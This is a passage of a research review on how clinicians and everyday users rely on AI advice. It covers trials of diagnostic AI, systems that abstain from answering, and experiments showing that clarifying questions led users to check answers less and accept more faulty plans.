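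Clinicians may need to know why an AI's prediction is uncertain. In a survey reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), uncertainty estimates alone did not stop experts from being too confident in wrong predictions. Explaining the source of the uncertainty lowered their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty and raised it in correct predictions with low uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and some experts became more confident in them because the explanation matched their own doubts. The survey had only nine questions and measured confidence rather than medical decisions.

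Clinicians who get better at recognising uncertainty don't necessarily make better diagnoses. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise and explain uncertain diagnoses. In a test on 200 cases, its help improved medical experts' recognition of uncertainty by 10.7% but did not substantially improve their diagnostic accuracy. The experts' first diagnoses were wrong in 38 cases, and ConfiDx's diagnosis differed from theirs in 28 of these, which gave them reason to reconsider. But its diagnosis also differed in 14 of the 162 cases they got right, and it was less accurate than they were overall, so they had good reason to keep their own view.

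Some systems already give an explicit "no prediction." *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports that an AI for classifying polyps did so often, but the study measured only the AI's own diagnoses, not what endoscopists decided when it made no prediction.

### Trials in which the AI always answers

The 2026 trials of AI help compare clinicians with and without AI, and none includes a group for whom the system withholds doubtful answers. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without, after statistical adjustment. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared the same two conditions with 97 participants.

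Such trials can still show how much harm wrong answers do, and so how much withholding them might prevent. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong answers that came without a supporting citation but only 35% of those that had one. Withholding an answer would therefore prevent the most harm when the answer is wrong but looks well supported.

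Less experienced clinicians may be more vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to judge from written records whether children had autism. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right two-thirds of the time. These results come from only about ten decisions in total, but they are consistent with the larger effect of wrong predictions on physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

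### Clinicians' views of systems that always answer

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) spoke to 11 physicians at a Belgian university hospital for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians also worried about being liable for decisions that relied on a system they could neither modify nor audit. A tool that abstained would address the radiologist's complaint, but it would leave the physician responsible for the hardest cases.

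In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice raised a similar concern about language models, which they said could sound very certain and reveal their limits only when challenged. Most said that using a model made them feel less unsure, mainly because it confirmed what they already thought. One called this "a false sense of security". A system that abstained in doubtful cases would not give this reassurance, so a trainee might be more likely to order a test or ask a colleague.

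### Requests for scans and second opinions

AI answers may make clinicians less likely to seek more information, just as lay people with an AI were found to stop saying "I don't know". In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, Keller, Rohner and Honigmann (2024) gave 22 hospital residents 20 cases of wrist injury. The residents could diagnose from the X-ray, request a CT scan or consult a senior doctor. Twelve of the residents had help from an AI that marked fractures.

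| | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed without a scan or senior advice | 52% | 75% |
| Requested a CT scan | 28% | 14% |
| Consulted a senior doctor | 21% | 11% |
| Right when diagnosing without help | 92% | 100% |

The fall in scans was statistically significant, but the fall in consultations was not. Residents with the AI also had an average of 45 months of clinical experience, compared with 25 for those without it, which may have reduced their need for help.

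Fewer scans were a benefit here because the AI was right about all 20 cases. If it had missed a fracture, the same reluctance to order a scan would have removed the check most likely to reveal the mistake. The residents had little reason to suspect a mistake, since the researchers had told them that the tool was 98.5% accurate.

AI can also increase testing. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies, none of which showed a fall in unnecessary referrals. In one experiment, 121 clinicians assessed patients remotely for strep throat. The average rate of confirmatory testing was 0.30 with a familiar clinical score, but 0.45 and 0.51 with two versions of an AI prediction, although the AI was always right. The clinicians also trusted the AI slightly less than the score. The result may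 differ from the wrist experiment because the AI replaced a tool these clinicians already trusted, whereas the residents would otherwise have had no tool.

Neither experiment included wrong or withheld answers, so it is unknown whether abstention would lead clinicians to order the right extra tests. Jabbour and colleagues' survey could not test this either, because participants could choose only diagnoses and treatments. A hospital doctor who is unsure about pneumonia can also repeat the X-ray, call a specialist or re-examine the patient in an hour. Some of the treatments that participants missed might have followed later in a real hospital.

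## How clarifying questions change what users accept

When a system asks for missing information, its answer usually fits the user better, but the user still has to notice any remaining mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people who had answered the assistant's clarifying questions spent less time checking its answer and accepted more faulty ones. Other experiments have found that questions save time, help people choose correctly or make them more satisfied.

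### Two questions before a plan

The 180 participants used a chat assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock, renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Each completed three of the six scenarios. A scenario had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference left open to the participant. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or pay someone to do it.

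Half the participants got the assistant's answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, covering two of the three parts, and got an answer that followed those preferences. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, and any preference the assistant had not asked about was chosen at random.

Each participant read three answers, one of which met every requirement. The other two each broke one requirement, for instance by recommending self-installation with a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the broken requirement by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, which stayed on screen while they read.

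| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Answers followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults named in a request | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming faults. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. Participants who had answered questions also spent less time reading correct answers (53 seconds compared with 76), so the other group's longer reading times were not only due to finding more faults and stopping to examine them.

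Both groups received the same share of faulty answers, so the experiment measured how questions affected users but did not measure any improvement in the answers' accuracy. In real use, the information users give in reply should prevent some faults. If users accepted faulty answers at the rates in the table, questions would have to cut the share of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted faults from rising (39/52 = 0.75).

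The acceptance rates may overstate how many faults people missed because of the questions. Participants asked for a different option on 19% of answers when the assistant had to guess their preferences, compared with 11% when it asked questions first. If someone missed the fault in a plan but rejected the plan because they wanted a different hotel, they still counted as not accepting it.

On the stricter test of naming the fault, the eight-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). When the researchers explained the faults at the end, participants said they had noticed 50% of them without questions and 40% with questions, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.075). The evidence that questions make people accept more plans is therefore stronger than the evidence that questions make them overlook faults.

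### Faults in the parts a question had touched

For each participant in the question group, the plan had one fault in a part that a question had covered and one in a part that no question had covered. The researchers put each fault in both positions equally often, so the faults in one position were no easier to spot than those in the other.

| | Answer accepted unchanged | Faulty paragraph left as it was | Fault named |
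|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Questions, fault in a part not asked about | 43% | 59% | 37% |
| Questions, fault in a part asked about | 60% | 72% | 23% |

Participants accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked them about, and 43% when it was elsewhere (p = 0.019). They were also less likely to name the fault when it was in a part they had been asked about. When it was elsewhere, they did about as well as people who had received no questions, so nearly all the extra acceptance came from the parts the assistant had asked about.

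Across both groups, participants left the plan's faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem. They left it unchanged in 90% of the cases where they had only suspected a problem, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing.

### Whether feeling understood makes people check less

Zheng and colleagues explain the result with a theory of conversation in which people use questions and replies to assure themselves that they understand each other well enough to go on. A participant who says they want to fit the lock themselves and then reads a plan for doing so may feel that installation is settled. But the question was about who would fit the lock, and the reply did nothing to ensure that the parts would arrive on time.

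Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On seven-point scales, those who had answered questions felt the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 compared with 5.7). Trust did not differ significantly, so they may have considered the task settled without thinking the assistant was more reliable in general.

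The experiment can't confirm that people checked less because they felt understood. Random assignment to the two groups supports the conclusion that questions followed by tailored answers changed behaviour, but tailoring alone might have the same effect. Readers may scrutinise a paragraph less when it matches their own choice than when it is based on a random one, which would also explain why faults survived more often in the parts covered by questions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not separate the two explanations.

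Participants may have read faster partly because they had already considered two of the choices before the answer appeared. They also gave their ratings after deciding which plans to accept, so someone who had missed a fault might have felt well understood because the plan looked good.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group tailored answers without asking them questions, using preferences from an earlier survey. If that group checked the answers as little as people who had just answered questions, the tailoring would explain the reduced checking. More checking in that group would suggest that answering questions has an effect of its own.

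### Questions prompted by doubt

The assistant in this experiment asked everyone in the question group about their preferences, regardless of how confident a model would have been in its answer. A system that estimated how useful a reply would be would ask more selectively.

The result probably carries over to requests with several meanings, because the user also gives a reply and sees it reflected in the answer. A user who says they meant the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* may not check the cast list that follows. The effect is less clear when the question reveals that the model is unsure, because Zheng and colleagues' assistant gave no sign of doubt. A user who reads "I can't tell which medicine you mean" might be more careful, just as lay volunteers did slightly better on wildlife photographs when they knew the AI had deferred.

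Whether people notice an error also depends on its type. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified an answer that broke a requirement, but only one identified an answer that contradicted its sources. The main experiment therefore used only errors that broke a requirement. Factual errors often remain after a clarifying question, and the pilot suggests that people miss most of them. Nobody in the experiment had to buy the lock or live in the apartment, so the effect may also be smaller when people have more at stake.

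### Measured gains in programming and search

Questions can save time when someone checks the result. *Dango* (2025) describes a system that turns a user's instructions into a script for cleaning data tables. In a test with 38 people, two versions of the system differed only in whether they asked multiple-choice questions about unclear instructions. With questions, people finished in an average of 3 minutes 30 seconds, 32% less time than without them, and made an average of 1.43 attempts instead of 1.66. Ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ significantly.

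Everyone finished with a correct script in both versions. A wrong submission counted as an attempt and the participant had to continue, so no fault could remain at the end, unlike in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The results show that questions helped people reach a correct script sooner, but not whether people would have accepted a faulty one if nobody had checked it.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) measured which code people accepted. Fifteen programmers each completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to pick the one correct program from five suggestions. The other four were faulty programs that GPT-3.5 had generated. One assistant displayed all five. Another first asked two questions in the form of tests, such as whether a function that finds the smallest missing number should return 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, and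 then removed any program that conflicted with the replies.

| | No questions | Is this output right? | What should the output be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was significant, but the differences in time were not. Removing programs explains only part of the gain. Participants who replied correctly still had three or four programs to choose from, so the chance of picking the right one at random rose from 20% to at most 33%. The tests probably also helped by giving participants a concrete example to check the remaining programs against. With only 15 participants, the size of the gain is uncertain.

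These questions were about what the program had to do, whereas Zheng and colleagues' questions were about a preference and didn't mention the requirement. That may be why only the first kind helped people find faults.

Asking also creates a new source of error, because users can give wrong replies. When the third assistant asked programmers to supply the output for the missing-number test, half got it wrong. A wrong reply removes the correct program from the list. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that users of a product search system were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, but 12% to 17% of their replies were wrong. Between 66% and 84% of users found the system helpful.

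Zheng and colleagues cite work on web search by Zou and colleagues (2023), in which good clarifying questions improved people's search performance and poor ones made it worse. They also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, which found that questions can increase users' trust and confidence but require more mental effort.

### What users say about being asked

Other studies measured only what people thought of the questions and answers. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), 65 people requested a short document, such as a letter or memo, and answered three questions about it. Participants then compared a version based on their replies with one based only on the original request. They preferred the version that used their replies in 41 of 71 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in five.

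Users refined one or both versions in 36 of these cases, after which the preference was 18 to 13 and no longer statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favoured the version with replies, because its prompt asked for "creative original insights" and the other prompt did not. About 59% of users disagreed that answering the questions was annoying, and 74% said the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. That reflection could be a benefit even if the document is no better.

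In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with both an ordinary chatbot and one designed to ask for context. The context-seeking chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in its first response in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People rated the context-seeking chatbot as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference when asked which they would choose for a future topic.

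Conversations with the chatbot that asked questions were longer (4.5 turns compared with 3.7). It also had a different layout, with the questions in one column and the current answer in another, so the ratings reflect both the questions and the layout. The researchers chose this layout because people had overlooked questions in an earlier version. In a test of that version, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions, which were often buried in long responses. One participant said "they're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about".

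None of these ratings measure whether people would make better health decisions. Zheng and colleagues' participants were also more satisfied after clarifying questions, even though they accepted more faulty plans.

### Patients and doctors who decide after the questions

Patients often don't know which details matter, so questions could be especially useful in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Sayres and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to users struggling to supply the necessary context.

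In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 lay people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked whether the patient should seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat the problem at home. Participants answered again after seeing advice from either Ada, an app that asks about symptoms, or ChatGPT, which had received the description in a single message. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT.

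Researchers entered the symptoms into Ada beforehand, and participants saw only the results. The experiment therefore shows that advice from a system that asks questions can improve decisions, but not that the questions caused the improvement. Ada may simply have given better or clearer advice. The experiment also couldn't detect the effect that Zheng and colleagues found, because Ada didn't ask the participants any questions.

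In a large trial at two Chinese hospitals, patients answered a chatbot's questions before seeing a specialist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot, called PreA, on their own, to use it with help from staff, or to go without it. PreA asked about the patient's history and wrote the doctor a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

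| | No chatbot | Chatbot without staff help |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | – | 3.5 minutes |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.07 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| Consultation | 4.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Usefulness of the report, rated by doctors, out of 5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The chatbot saved the doctor about a minute per patient and took three and a half minutes of the patient's time, though patients might have spent some of that time waiting anyway.

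Tao and colleagues found no significant differences in the doctors' recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. They take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's suggestions, but the same result also gives no sign that doctors made better decisions. The trial could have missed improvements, because doctors who had the reports left the corresponding part of their notes blank in about a quarter of cases or more.

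This trial doesn't isolate the effect of the questions either. Doctors in the chatbot groups received a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests together, while the reports for patients without the chatbot contained only age and sex. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* likewise notes that the trial tested more than the collection of information. A fairer test of the questions would compare the chatbot with a form on which patients described their problem in their own words, and check the doctors' diagnoses against the final ones.

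A Google trial used a stronger comparison but did not measure decisions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot built on the same model. One simply responded to health questions, while the other gathered context, explained what to expect at the appointment and suggested questions for the doctor. The analysis covered 802 adults.

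In surveys after 460 of the conversations, 73.8% of patients who had used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0% of the others. Clinicians who read a sample of conversations judged 67.2% of the structured ones comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the others. But patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, so patients who felt well prepared were not necessarily well prepared in clinicians' view. It is also impossible to separate the effect of gathering context from that of the other steps.

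*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that takes patients' histories before urgent-care appointments, but the study had no comparison group. None of these medical studies isolates the effect of a system's questions on patients' or doctors' decisions.

### Designs that keep users checking

Reminding people of the requirements may not be enough to make them check an answer. Zheng and colleagues told participants to compare each answer with the requirements and kept the list beside it, yet participants who had answered clarifying questions still accepted about half of the faulty plans.

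Zheng and colleagues also propose several designs that their experiment did not test. An assistant could label which parts of an answer follow the user's preferences, which requirements it has checked and which parts rest on assumptions. For the lock, it might show "self-installation: your choice" separately from "ready within a week: not checked". Zheng and colleagues warn that marking the whole topic as "covered" could make people check even less.

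The assistant could also run extra checks on the parts it had asked about, where users were most likely to accept faults. In the experiment, users accepted 60% of answers with faults in those parts, compared with 39% of faulty answers when the assistant had asked no questions. Correcting about 35% of the faults in those parts before showing the answer would bring the number accepted back to the level without questions. These checks take no effort from the user, but they depend on whether the assistant can recognise its own mistakes.

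The AI could also ask a question after its answer, such as whether the delivery date on the plan falls before the installation deadline. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments on similar methods. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but people liked these designs less. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that questions about the reasoning behind a claim helped people recognise flawed claims. Neither experiment tested whether such questions undo the effect of earlier questions about preferences.

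The programming experiment is closer to a direct test, because users confirmed what a program should do and could see the tests while choosing. They made better choices and reported less mental effort. But no group answered preference questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether confirming requirements would restore the checking that those questions reduce. A travel plan is also harder to test than a short program, which a user can run to check its output.
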